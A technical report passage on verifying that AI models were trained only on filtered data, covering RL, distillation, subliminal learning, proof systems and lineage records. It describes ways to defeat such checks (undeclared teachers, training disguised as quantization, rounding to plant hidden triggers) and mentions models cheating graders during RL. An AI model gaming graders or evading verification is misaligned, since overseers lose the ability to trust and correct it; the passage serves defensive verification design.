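When a developer releases a model's weights, its evidence doesn't cover changes made after they are downloaded. Anyone can fine-tune the weights on their own machines, and only they can attest to what they did. Someone who wants to restore hazardous knowledge will not publish an attestation, but a hospital that adapts the model might, because its users may want to know where the model came from. The hospital's attestation could start from the hash the developer released and cover the hospital's own data.

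A complete chain of evidence for an open model therefore helps people who want to know what they are running, but it doesn't restrain people who intend misuse, whose only barrier is the cost of retraining the model. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest protein model for less than $80, using sequences from public databases. They suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results partly support controlling data, because the models didn't readily learn one viral family from data on the others.

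### Search and retrieval

Even a perfect record of every training stage covers only what is in the weights. A model can also use text it is given when it runs, such as a document in the prompt or a page from a web search, and that text doesn't change the hash of the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions they generated from abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when they could see the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering protected better than either alone. But no model, including those with both safeguards, resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

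How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on where the text comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the text is on the open web, a person could search for it directly, and the model adds little. Connecting the model to a private collection of hazardous papers is more serious. A provider might also do this deliberately, since O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could give trusted users access to such a collection and keep it from everyone else.

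That arrangement is another version of the two-model problem. The provider would serve both groups the same weights, with the same hash and the same clean lineage, and only access to the database would differ. To check that the public doesn't have that access, a verifier would need to know which tools and document collections the server can reach, which a measurement of the weights doesn't include.

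## Reinforcement learning and distillation

Much of late training is now reinforcement learning, on text that doesn't exist until the run produces it. A web page the model reads during the run can influence the next weight update, unlike one it reads after deployment. Developers also use distillation, training one model to imitate another. In both cases, a developer can truthfully say that every document in the corpus passed the filter, even if the model learned from other sources that nobody filtered.

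### What goes into a reinforcement learning update

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developer, Reflection, generated over 100 million attempts in about four weeks of training.

A developer could run the filter on every attempt as the filtered model F generates it, but this would give the verifier little assurance. F's output depends on what it learned earlier, what its prompts and tool outputs contain, and what the grader rewards, so the verifier has to examine those sources.

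Prompts are the easiest to check, because the developer can commit to them and filter them in advance. Many tasks also have a reference answer. The model never sees it, but the model's output is scored against it, so the filtering policy should cover it too. Beam's report describes tasks from open collections, outside vendors and Reflection's own pipelines. In the mathematics and science pool, 11% of the questions were chemistry and 4% biology.

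Some tasks have no source document. To produce university mathematics questions, Reflection had a model design courses in 38 subject areas, write the teaching material, and compose questions from it. This method is harmless in mathematics, but in microbiology it would turn whatever the generating model had learned into training tasks. Although the developer could filter the resulting text, there would be no original paper for a filter to detect, so the generating model's own training also matters.

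Tools are harder to control. For its search tasks, Reflection gave the model a search engine and a browser, connected to the internet through an outside provider. The browser returned up to 8,000 tokens of a page at a time, about the length of a scientific paper. Reinforcement learning normally trains a model only on the tokens it wrote, not on the pages it read. But the model may copy or summarise a page in its reasoning, and if that attempt scores well, the update makes the copied text more likely. How much knowledge stays in the weights this way is an open question. A cautious developer could filter each page before it reaches the model and record a hash of every page delivered, since the live page may have changed by the time anyone inspects it.

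### What a grader can pass on

A grader may be a fixed program, such as one that runs tests on the model's code. A verifier can read such a program and check its hash. A grader may also be another model. Reflection used models to compare science answers with reference answers, to detect cheating, and to judge conversations against another model's reply.

Suppose the grader learned virology from unfiltered data. A pass or fail conveys at most one bit, so 100 million of them convey at most 12.5 megabytes, or about two million words of plain text. The real amount would be far smaller, because most scores have nothing to do with virology. F would also have to stumble on a correct answer before the grader could reward it. That is unlikely for a laboratory procedure with many steps, but easy for a question with four options, where repeated guessing would soon teach F the answer. (Reflection removed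 guessable questions, though for a different reason: they teach a model to guess instead of reasoning.)

A grader that returns only a score passes much less information to the model than a document does. If the grader also writes comments that the model reads, those comments can include any information the grader has.

The grader may also change during the run. Reflection updated the instructions for its cheating detector as the model found new ways to cheat. A hash taken at the start would not have covered the later versions.

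### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. If F is the student and the unfiltered model U is the teacher, F may learn from U what the filter removed. How well a filter can prevent this depends on what information F receives from U.

The simplest way to distill a model is to train the student on text the teacher wrote. The developer can filter this text as they would any other training text, but will make the same kinds of mistakes.

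In a richer method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary (152,000 tokens in Beam's case) at each position in a text. A text filter checks only the token that appears at each position. If a harmless case report reads "the patient received aspirin", the teacher's probabilities for the last word also show which other drugs it rated as likely.

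In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it. A filter would then be reading only what F itself wrote, while U's knowledge arrived as corrections. Beam's report gives the loss for one position as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_S(v) × log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

Here p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two distributions are equal.

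Each term is weighted by the student's own probability, so the loss initially has little effect on words to which the student gives very low probability. Suppose the teacher gives the right word a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. If all other words count as a single alternative, the initial gradient on the right word's score has a magnitude of about 0.009. If the loss used the teacher's probabilities as weights instead, the magnitude would be about 0.9, a hundred times larger. On-policy distillation with this loss may therefore be slow to teach the student F facts that it has never seen. This is inferred from the formula, not shown by experiment, and the gradient grows once the student starts to give the word more probability.

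### How Beam combines its teachers

Beam's two teachers, one for reasoning and long tasks and the other for safety and conversation, started from the same base model. Reflection merged them into a single student, also built from that base. The student first trained on both teachers' fine-tuning data and on answers sampled from the teachers. It then trained by on-policy distillation, with no other reward, on 512 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. The program chose a teacher by type of task: the reasoning teacher for science, code and search, the safety teacher for safety and conversation, and one of the two at random for some others.

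According to the Beam report, the merged model broadly recovered both teachers' performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it scored 90.0, compared with 90.2 for the reasoning teacher.

A record of this last step would contain the tasks, the student's attempts and the hashes of two teachers, but not the web pages that the reasoning teacher read during its own reinforcement learning. Beam shows that a current model's lineage can have several branches, and that unfiltered data in any of them could reach the final weights. This doesn't contradict anything Reflection has said, since it doesn't claim to have filtered hazardous biology.

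### Distillation can leave knowledge behind

Distillation doesn't always transfer everything a teacher model has learned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They used unlearning to suppress the Korean, then trained a randomly initialized student to match the resulting model's probabilities. In a second setting, they kept addition and subtraction and removed multiplication and division.

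They then tried to restore the missing ability with up to 500 updates. The suppressed models recovered it quickly, while the students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model trained on filtered data. The distillation text was ordinary unlabelled training data that still included the unwanted material, but the students did not pick up the knowledge because the teacher's probabilities no longer conveyed it.

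The student's starting weights mattered too. Lee and colleagues trained the original model, which knew Korean, to match a truly filtered model almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean quickly. An attestation of distillation therefore has to include the student's starting weights.

These results concern capabilities, but mostly in small, artificial settings. They also depend on how well the unlearning worked. One unlearning method left the model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another, and the student distilled from the first model was less resistant to relearning. The experiments on hazardous knowledge used Gemma-2-2B and a method that needs less compute, in which the student starts as a partly scrambled copy of the suppressed model instead of from random weights. This slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%,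 and other methods achieved a similar balance.

A student of this kind does not satisfy the strict filtering claim, because its teacher was trained on hazardous documents. A verifier could allow an exception for suppressed teachers, but would then rely on tests of the teacher's behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Conversely, a student can pick up something that its training text doesn't appear to contain. In the original experiment on subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a teacher instructed to love a certain animal continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy often named the teacher's. Such a preference is a disposition rather than knowledge. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief,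 Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and largely vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing.

Whether knowledge can pass the same way matters more for a filtering claim. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this. The researchers trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that no document describes. The teacher then wrote word lists and answered everyday instructions, and the researchers removed digits and task-related words from the text. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the function's outputs that a model predicts correctly.

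| What the teacher had learned | Type | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The random function | New skill | Probabilities on unrelated text | R² 0.92 | R² 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| The random function | New skill | The unrelated text alone | R² 0.92 | R² 0.00 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters | Skill the student partly had | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
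| Answering in French after a female name | Disposition | Probabilities on number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
| Cheating at chess | Disposition | Probabilities on number lists | Nearly every game | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

So a student can acquire part of a skill it lacked from outputs unrelated to that skill. In the clearest case, this worked only when the student saw the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. From the text alone, it learned only the format of the answers. The French rule also passed through plain text, but that took 50 times as many examples. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens. None of these experiments tested whether hazardous knowledge, which consists of many separate facts, returns through an unfiltered teacher.

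Transfer also tends to be weaker or absent when the teacher and student have different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually far weaker than between identical models. Among runs that beat every control, the median rise in the chosen animal's probability was 35 percentage points for identical Pythia models and 0.8 points for Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. They also saw transfer when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter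 model, whereas Nief and colleagues had found that the effect disappeared without an adapter.

The same researchers tested on-policy distillation with the kind of loss Reflection used. The student continued ordinary text, the researchers screened out mentions of the animal, and the teacher supplied only probabilities. The preference still passed to the student. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. In a related test, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, which greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. Such transfer is strongest when the student and teacher share a base model, as Beam's student and teachers do.

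Defences are at an early stage. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work mostly removed the effect by ignoring the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another method that stops the trait from showing but doesn't stop the student from learning it.

The policy should therefore cover how a teacher was trained as well as whether its text passed the filter. A developer who needs an unfiltered teacher, perhaps for mathematics, would take the least risk by choosing one with a different base model from the student's and using only its text on unrelated subjects. This would still be an exception to the strict claim.

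### What the attestation would have to contain

For generated data, "passed the filter" needs a wider definition. One workable version is that all outside text passed the policy, and that every model that wrote, selected or scored the data meets the full filtering claim itself. Applying that definition requires a record of each input:

| Input | What to record | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
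| Prompts and reference answers | Hash of the set | Filter result, and the lineage of any model that wrote them |
| Environment | Hashes of its files and software, and of every page delivered | Filter result for the files and pages |
| The model's attempts | Text, weights used, random seed and sampling settings | Evidence that these weights produced the text |
| Grader | Hash of its program or weights, and of its instructions | Lineage, if it is a model |
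| Teacher | Hash of its weights, and the type of output it supplied | Lineage |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have proposed proofs of pretraining that don't yet cover reinforcement learning, and they list much of this as an open problem. The developer would commit to the random seeds, so that a given set of weights always produces the same attempt, and the proof would check the stored attempt against that result. A reward model (a grader trained to score answers) would need a separate commitment to its training run, as would the reference model, a frozen copy that many methods use to keep the new model from drifting too far. The researchers recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed rule can decide the reward, so no reward model is needed.

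Current practice makes even that difficult. Reflection updated the weights while attempts were still in progress, because some took more than six hours. One attempt could therefore come from several versions of the model, and the tokens in a training batch were on average five versions old. Within a single reply, the server could combine new weights with intermediate results computed by old ones. Beam's report says Reflection recorded which version produced each token, which would help a verifier. But reproducing an attempt exactly would also require knowing when each update reached the server and what the server had stored at that moment.

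### Proving which reward model gave a score

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, offer a way to prove the grader's part. Their system, whose name stands for verifiable reward-model-as-a-service, is for customers who pay an outside provider to score answers and want to know that it used the agreed model. It works in four steps:

1. The request gets an identifier, computed from hashes of the prompt and response, the identities of the customer and service, and a number used only once.
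2. The provider runs the reward model and records the calculation as a series of small tasks, such as a matrix multiplication or a table lookup.
3. It proves that each task is correct, combines the proofs, and links the weights used to a public commitment.
4. It returns the score with the proof, the request identifier, the commitment, and identifiers for the numerical settings and the checking software.

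An auditor can then check the score without rerunning the model or seeing all of its weights. The identifiers matter because a correct calculation can still belong to the wrong request or model version. In a comparison, an ordinary proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution in the identifiers, while VRMaaS rejected every substitution tested.

Liao and colleagues tried reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. A proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check. At 50 seconds each, proofs for 100 million attempts would occupy one prover for about 158 years. Proofs for a random sample of one in 10,000 attempts would take six days, so sampling is realistic if the developer commits to all the scores before the sample is drawn. But Beam's attempts were often much longer than 1,024 tokens, so the proofs would take longer than these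 estimates.

The proof has three limits as evidence for a filtering claim. It covers a version of the reward model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which agreed with the original on 93.5 to 99% of comparisons between answers, so the developer must train on the proved scores rather than the original model's. It also starts after the software has turned the text into numbers, so the verifier must check separately that those numbers represent the stated response. Finally, it shows which weights produced the score but not what data they were trained on, so a reward model trained on unfiltered virology papers would produce equally valid proofs.

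### Where the batch came from

Proofs of scores and updates don't show where the text came from. Suppose a developer records every update with Liu and Sharma's signed tape and declares that each batch contains only F's own attempts, when U wrote half of them. The tape commits to the batch that the program used, and replaying the update gives the recorded weights, so every check succeeds. A VRMaaS proof would also succeed, because the reward model did score U's text.

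To rule this out, each attempt needs its own attestation that weights with a given hash produced this text from this prompt. The batch's hash must then match those texts. Chantasantitam and colleagues' format for attesting a model's answers could supply these attestations, since it already covers the weights, question, answer and earlier conversation. But it allows only one set of weights per answer, so it wouldn't work for a run that changes the weights partway through an attempt.

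The developer also decides which attempts to keep. If F produces a million attempts and U picks the thousand that F trains on, F wrote every word, but U acted as a grader and the record doesn't show it. The attestation therefore has to cover the selection rule and the discarded attempts as well as the batch.

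## Linking attestations across every stage

A developer could hold a valid attestation for every stage of F's training and still deploy a model that never went through all those stages. Each attestation covers one computation and doesn't show that the stage started from the weights the previous stage produced. To support a claim about the deployed weights, the verifier has to link the attestations.

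### The linking rule

Suppose every stage leaves a record with five entries: the hash of the weights it started from, the hashes of its other inputs, the hash of the program, the hash of the weights it produced, and a filter statement. The filter statement contains the hash of the filter policy and the evidence that this stage's data passed it. The records support the full claim if two conditions hold:

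- The hash of each stage's input weights equals an output hash in an earlier valid record. The only exception is a random starting point, which the verifier can regenerate from its seed.
- Each record has its own filter statement, covering all the data that the stage used.

The first condition also prevents anyone from presenting finished weights as the start of a new run, since those weights would need an earlier record of their own. The condition works only if all the records use the same method to hash weights, including the same shard length.

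Guo, Paverd and colleagues, in *VerifiableFL*, turned a similar rule into a procedure for federated learning, where several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each step runs in an isolated environment, which signs a record of the hashes of the inputs, code and outputs. An auditor then does the following:

1. Discard every record whose signature is invalid.
2. Link two records wherever an output hash of one equals an input hash of the other.
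3. Compare the hash of each program with a list of accepted programs.
4. Compare the shape of the linked records with the shape that the agreed procedure should produce.

The last check is necessary because skipping a step can leave every link intact. In one example, a participant bypasses the step that adds noise for privacy and sends the result straight on. All the hashes match, but one record is missing. A developer who trains on the raw corpus produces the same pattern, so the verifier has to know that a filter record should come between the raw corpus and the training run. The auditor can check this by comparing hashes, without reading the data. In tests, the isolated environment and the records together reduced training throughput by less than 12%.

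### The filtered model's records

The table shows what the records for F might look like. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 hexadecimal characters, but these have four.

| Record | Stage | Weights in | Other inputs | Weights out | Filter statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining | 00f3 (from a seed) | Web corpus 7d20 | a41c | 7d20 passed |
| 2 | Mid-training | a41c | Selected mix 19be | 5e07 | 19be passed |
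| 3 | Fine-tuning | 5e07 | Example answers c832 | b9d2 | c832 passed the fine-tuning rule |
| 4 | Training the grader | b9d2 | Rated answers 93c4 | 2f75 | 93c4 passed |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning | b9d2 | Prompts 40aa, web pages e613, grader 2f75 | 8c3e | 40aa and e613 passed |
| 6 | Quantization | 8c3e | Calibration text 6b91 | d750 | 6b91 passed |
| 7 | Deployment | d750 | None | d750 | No new data |

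Record 5 would also need the model's attempts and their scores, which the table leaves out.

The verifier works backwards from the deployed weights, d750. The stage in record 6 produced them from 8c3e, the stage in record 5 produced 8c3e from b9d2, and so on back to 00f3, which the verifier regenerates from the seed. Record 5 lists a second input model, the grader 2f75. The verifier traces it through record 4 to b9d2, where the two paths meet.

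### From a chain to a graph

Most models with a complicated history have several branches. A merged model has one input hash for each parent. A distilled model has the student's starting weights and at least one teacher as inputs. The records then form a graph, and the verifier has to follow every branch back to a valid starting point, checking any shared ancestor only once.

Some models in the graph can't meet the filtering claim. A classifier that recognises papers on dangerous viruses probably had to learn from such papers. If the filter uses such a classifier, the policy has to exempt it by its hash and limit its role to keeping or removing documents.

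The guarantee for the deployed weights is only as strong as the weakest record in the graph, because the developer can choose where to cheat. Suppose six of the seven records come from methods that detect cheating 99.9% of the time, and the other comes from a method that detects it 53% of the time, as in the earlier example of replaying 1% of updates. A developer who knows this will cheat in the stage with the weaker record, and more evidence about pretraining would not improve the verifier's 53% chance of noticing. Filtering policies limit the guarantee in the same way, so if the mid-training filter covered only English text, the claim about the final model covers only English text.

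The chance of a false alarm, by contrast, rises with each added check. If each of the seven checks has a 1% chance of rejecting an honest developer's record, that developer has a 6.8% chance of failing at least one.

### Four ways to cheat

The linking rule catches two common deceptions directly. Two others leave every link intact.

| Cheat | Effect on the hashes | What catches it | What lets it through |
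|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped checkpoint: the developer deploys U, with hash 3fa9 | No record has 3fa9 as an output | The linking rule | A deployment record that doesn't measure the running model |
| Undeclared extra stage: the developer trains b9d2 on virology papers, which gives 61c0, and starts reinforcement learning from there | Record 5 has input 61c0, which no record produced | The linking rule | Hiding the training inside a declared stage, for example as one unchecked update |
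| Training disguised as conversion: the developer trains 8c3e further, quantizes the result and records only "quantization" | Every link matches | Repeating the conversion, or attesting the program that performed it | Checking only the size of the rounding errors |
| Undeclared teacher: U writes text, which the developer uses as ordinary training data | Every link matches | A record of where each dataset came from | Accepting any text that passes the filter |

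These results assume that something other than the developer measured the hashes. If the developer alone writes the records, it can enter b9d2 where the true hash was 61c0.

Conversion is the easier of the two difficult cases because the verifier can repeat a fully specified conversion and compare the results. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in October 2026, defines a weaker check. Its quantization record lists each layer's hash before and after quantization, the largest rounding error, and the mean squared rounding error. The verifier rejects a model whose errors exceed a limit set for the quantization method used.

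In the earlier example with a step of 0.10, rounding to the nearest value never causes an error above 0.05. But some methods round certain weights the other way to improve the overall result, so the error limit for those methods would have to be closer to 0.10. A weight of 0.46 could then become either 0.4 or 0.5, and the developer could choose whichever was closer to the secretly trained version. The rounding attack described earlier used the same freedom to plant hidden triggers, but nobody seems to have tested whether it could restore much virology knowledge.

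Sharif's format also shows why a record needs the hash of the starting weights. Its record for a set of weights refers to the training data but not to any earlier weights, and the proposal has no separate record for fine-tuning or for a teacher. A developer could train F on virology papers and sign a new record for the result that refers to the original filtered corpus, and every reference in the chain would be valid.

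The undeclared teacher is harder to detect. If the student learns from U's probabilities, the training program has to read either U's weights or a file of probabilities, and a system that hashes everything the program reads would show an input with no matching record. But text that U wrote earlier on another machine looks like any other document. Spoczynski and colleagues' software monitors only the pipelines it runs in, so their claim that its log makes undeclared dependencies detectable seems too optimistic for this case.

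A stricter policy could require developers to state the origin of every dataset, and synthetic text would need an attestation of the model that generated it. Web text has no such attestation, and some of it is model-generated, so a developer could probably pass off a moderate amount of U's output as web pages.

### Five designs compared

Several existing designs keep records of this kind. Spoczynski and colleagues' Atlas and Balan and colleagues' linked proofs aim to cover a model's whole history. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a proof of concept that covers fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate" that examines signed claims before an organisation uses a model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a Chinese institute's report on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a tracking system for internal use.

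| Design | What backs a record | What links it to earlier stages | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | A TEE's signature and a transparency log | The hash of the record for each input | Fine-tuning of small models |
| AICert | A security chip's signature | The hash of the base model | Fine-tuning |
| Promotion gate | The signature of whoever makes the claim | Hashes of data and code | No results yet |
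| Linked proofs | Zero-knowledge proofs | Commitments to earlier outputs | No complete pipeline |
| T-Rex manifests | The developer's own files | Mostly file paths and identifiers | Further training of DeepSeek-V4 |

### Atlas

Atlas comes closest to implementing the linking rule. A monitoring program runs beside each stage of the pipeline and hashes every input and output file. The stage itself runs in a TEE, which is Intel's TDX in the prototype. When the stage ends, the monitor signs a record with a key that the TEE generated. The record uses the C2PA format for media histories and goes into a transparency log that extends Rekor, the public log that Sigstore uses for software signatures.

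Each record contains the hash of every input and the hash of that input's earlier record. If the developer later alters a filter statement, the hash of that record changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the records that depend on it.

Before a stage uses a model or dataset, Atlas checks it in three steps. It first verifies the signatures and compares the file's hash with the expected value in the log. It then checks the TEE's evidence that the earlier stage ran as expected. Finally, it follows the links back as far as the verifier's policy requires. For a filtering claim, the policy must require following them all the way to the random starting weights. If the verifier stopped after two records, it would check F's quantization and reinforcement learning but not its pretraining.

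Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a reranker, which sorts search results. The reranker versions were built on models of about 2 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, mostly because generating the records took time. These jobs are much smaller than pretraining a large model. The prototype also depends on an ordinary processor's TEE, and they list attestation for GPUs as an obstacle and support for distributed training as future work.

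The design treats companies that produce models as possible adversaries, as a filtering claim requires, but it trusts whoever runs the transparency log. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run logs. If the developer ran the log for its own filtering claim, it would control the expected values, so the verifier should insist on an independent operator.

### AICert

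AICert relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that most servers already have. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the company Mithril Security developed it together. Mithril Security describes how it makes a certificate:

1. As the machine starts, the TPM stores hashes of the firmware and software in a set of registers.
2. AICert downloads the base model and the other inputs, hashes them and adds the hashes to register 14.
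3. It runs the fine-tuning and adds the hashes of the outputs to register 8.
4. The TPM signs a statement that contains the registers.

A register holds a running hash of everything added to it, so the verifier also needs the list of separate hashes to find the base model's own hash. The verifier can check that list by recomputing the register from it. Two jobs' certificates are linked if the output of the first job is the base model of the second.

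A TPM records which software started, but unlike a TEE, it doesn't isolate the running computation from the machine's owner. Aguirre and Millet also acknowledge that the prototype covers only fine-tuning, works only with publicly available data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and has had no outside audit. They present fine-tuning as a stand-in for full training.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) replaces the trusted chip with a trusted organisation. A neutral third party runs the training platform, observes each job and signs a record of the data, model and environment. This may suit a small company that rents its computers, but a leading developer is less likely to move its training to someone else's platform.

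### The promotion gate

Tan and colleagues build on tools for securing ordinary software. One is in-toto, an open format for signed statements that each contain a file's hash and a claim about that file. Another is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for records of how someone built a piece of software. Google (2023) suggested that SLSA could provide similar information about machine-learning models, since its records include all the inputs to a build. However, an SLSA record covers only one build, so the verifier still has to find a record for each input. A third tool, Sigstore, supplies the signatures.

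According to ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a model's signature, SLSA record and component list can all be in-toto statements. Because these statements are separate, the developer could quietly delete an unfavourable one. The verifier should therefore decide in advance which statements it requires and treat a missing one as a failure.

The training claims proposed by Tan and colleagues cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, and details of the run, including the hashes of its outputs. They don't include the starting weights, although the configuration files may name them. To apply the linking rule, someone would have to add the hash of the starting weights to the claims.

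The gate checks the signatures and claims, scans the files, and then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no identified signer, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists what is missing. The paper outlines how to evaluate the gate but has no results yet.

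A gate that refuses any model without a complete set of records protects whoever runs it, which could be a hospital or a government buyer. A gate inside the developer's company gives outsiders little assurance, because the developer could sign whatever claims the gate requires.

### Linked proofs

Balan and colleagues want each stage to produce a zero-knowledge proof that covers its link to the previous stage. Each stage checks the previous outputs against their commitments, performs its own computation and commits to the new outputs. Its proof covers both the computation and the new commitments. The researchers compare this to incrementally verifiable computation, in which each new proof also confirms the previous one, so only the last proof needs checking.

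They give three reasons for not proving the whole pipeline at once. Developers might have to redesign such a proof for every new architecture or data format. Each answer to a user would need a fresh proof of the entire training run. And proof methods that work well for a model's training may not be efficient for proving its answers.

Linking is harder when the weights are secret. A commitment that hides its contents includes a random number, so two commitments to the same weights look unrelated, and the verifier can't match them by comparing them. The developer has to reuse the commitment from each proof in the next one, or add a proof that both commitments contain the same weights.

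The most serious gap for a filtering claim comes before training. Balan and colleagues found few proofs for the step that turns raw data into training data. If the filter is an AI classifier, they suggest proving each of its decisions and combining the proofs. Even at one second per document, a billion documents would take one prover about 32 years, or a thousand provers about 12 days. A TEE could run the same filter at close to normal speed.

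*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) suggests using the designs together in layers. Its own system would show that a particular operation ran and produced a particular output, a single-stage attestation such as PAL\*M would establish properties of the result, and Atlas would store the evidence in the model's history. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly proposes combining provenance records that establish which datasets were eligible with proofs of which batches the training used.

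### Manifests for internal use

The T-Rex system covers almost the same path as the example for F: continued pretraining, fine-tuning, conversion to another file format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a manifest, a file that lists its inputs, outputs and settings, and stores a copy in a central registry. The team can then trace a benchmark score to the server that produced it, the weights on that server and the training run that produced those weights. The manifest identifies the model by its weights directory and training history, because a server can keep the same name and address when its model changes.

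Each link has a confidence level. The highest level means that one stage directly read the previous stage's manifest. The next level means that file paths match, as when fine-tuning loaded a checkpoint from the location where continued pretraining had saved one. If the system can't establish a link, it marks the link as missing.

A matching path doesn't show that the file stayed the same. If someone overwrote F's checkpoint with U's at the same location, the manifests would still link. The described links also don't depend on signatures or weight hashes, so a developer could edit a manifest as easily as any other file.

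The system was built to help a team understand its own experiments, so that isn't a fault. It would help an honest developer find many accidental mix-ups, and it shows that recording the whole path needn't disrupt existing work. Adding hashes would catch overwritten files. A sceptical verifier would also need evidence that someone other than the developer measured those hashes, which is harder to provide.

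### Starting points without records

The manifests in the T-Rex chain also can't show what went into the original pretraining, because the institute started from DeepSeek-V4, which another company had trained. Anyone who builds on third-party weights or on an older model of their own faces the same problem.

Writing the missing record afterwards doesn't solve the problem. T-Rex lets the team register old runs from saved configuration files and checkpoints, which is reasonable for comparing experiments. But the team could have made up such a record, as with the forged logs described earlier, so a sceptical verifier should give it little weight.

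*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a method for checking a developer's claim that one model descends from another. The method doesn't reconstruct the original training, so it could confirm that a model came from DeepSeek-V4 without showing what DeepSeek-V4 had learned.

CoSAI recommends fallback procedures that preserve partial verification when earlier records are missing. For F, this could mean a narrower claim, for example that no data used in training after the weights with hash 5e07 failed the policy. Such a claim is useful if the policy concerns something that could enter only later, such as one customer's confidential files. It is much less useful for virology, because filtering the data at every later stage doesn't remove what the base model learned from the open web.

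The gap also affects supporting models. A developer may train F from scratch with perfect records but use a third-party model to write mathematics questions or grade answers. Under the strict rule, that model needs records too. The first complete chains will therefore probably come from developers who train all their supporting models themselves or use none.

### When a filter turns out to be faulty

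Suppose someone discovers that the filter for F's mid-training mix skipped every PDF. Record 2 is still authentic, because that version of the filter did pass that dataset, but the record's filter statement no longer supports the claim.

CoSAI describes auditors tracing a biased model back to a compromised data source. They can also follow the same links forward to find which models the fault affects. Everything that descends from record 2 is in doubt: the mid-trained weights 5e07, the fine-tuned weights b9d2, the grader 2f75, the reinforcement-learned weights 8c3e and the deployed weights d750. The pretrained weights a41c are not affected.

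The developer may not have to retrain anything. If they kept the mid-training mix, they can run the corrected filter over it. If every document passes, a new filter statement for the same dataset hash repairs the whole chain, at a small fraction of the cost of training. If the corrected filter flags some documents, the strict claim fails for all five sets of weights. The developer then has to return to a41c and repeat the later stages, or withdraw the claim. A developer who deleted the data can't run this check.

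Verifiers also need to learn about the fault. The old record's signature stays valid, and a transparency log is designed to prevent anyone from deleting the record. In Atlas, replacing the record would also break the links from later records. The correction therefore has to be a separate notice, and verifiers have to look for notices whenever they check a record instead of relying on the signature alone. Sharif's proposal includes signed notices for compromised keys, but only for keys that sign a model's answers, and has none for faulty data records.

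The developer has a reason to delay a notice, so an auditor or outside researcher should also be able to publish one, with evidence that others can check. A notice can lead a provider to withdraw a served model, but for released weights it can only warn people who already have a copy.

### Frequent releases

Releases can share some of their records. If the developer produces a version every two weeks from the mid-trained weights 5e07, records 1 and 2 apply to all 26 releases in a year, and only the later records change.

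Linking takes little computation. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, takes up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Hashing that at one gigabyte per second takes 53 minutes, and many processors can share the work. Reviewing the code may take more effort. Whenever the developer changes the training program, its hash changes, and somebody has to examine the new version before adding it to the list of accepted programs. A developer who wants to limit this work has a reason to keep the program small and stable.

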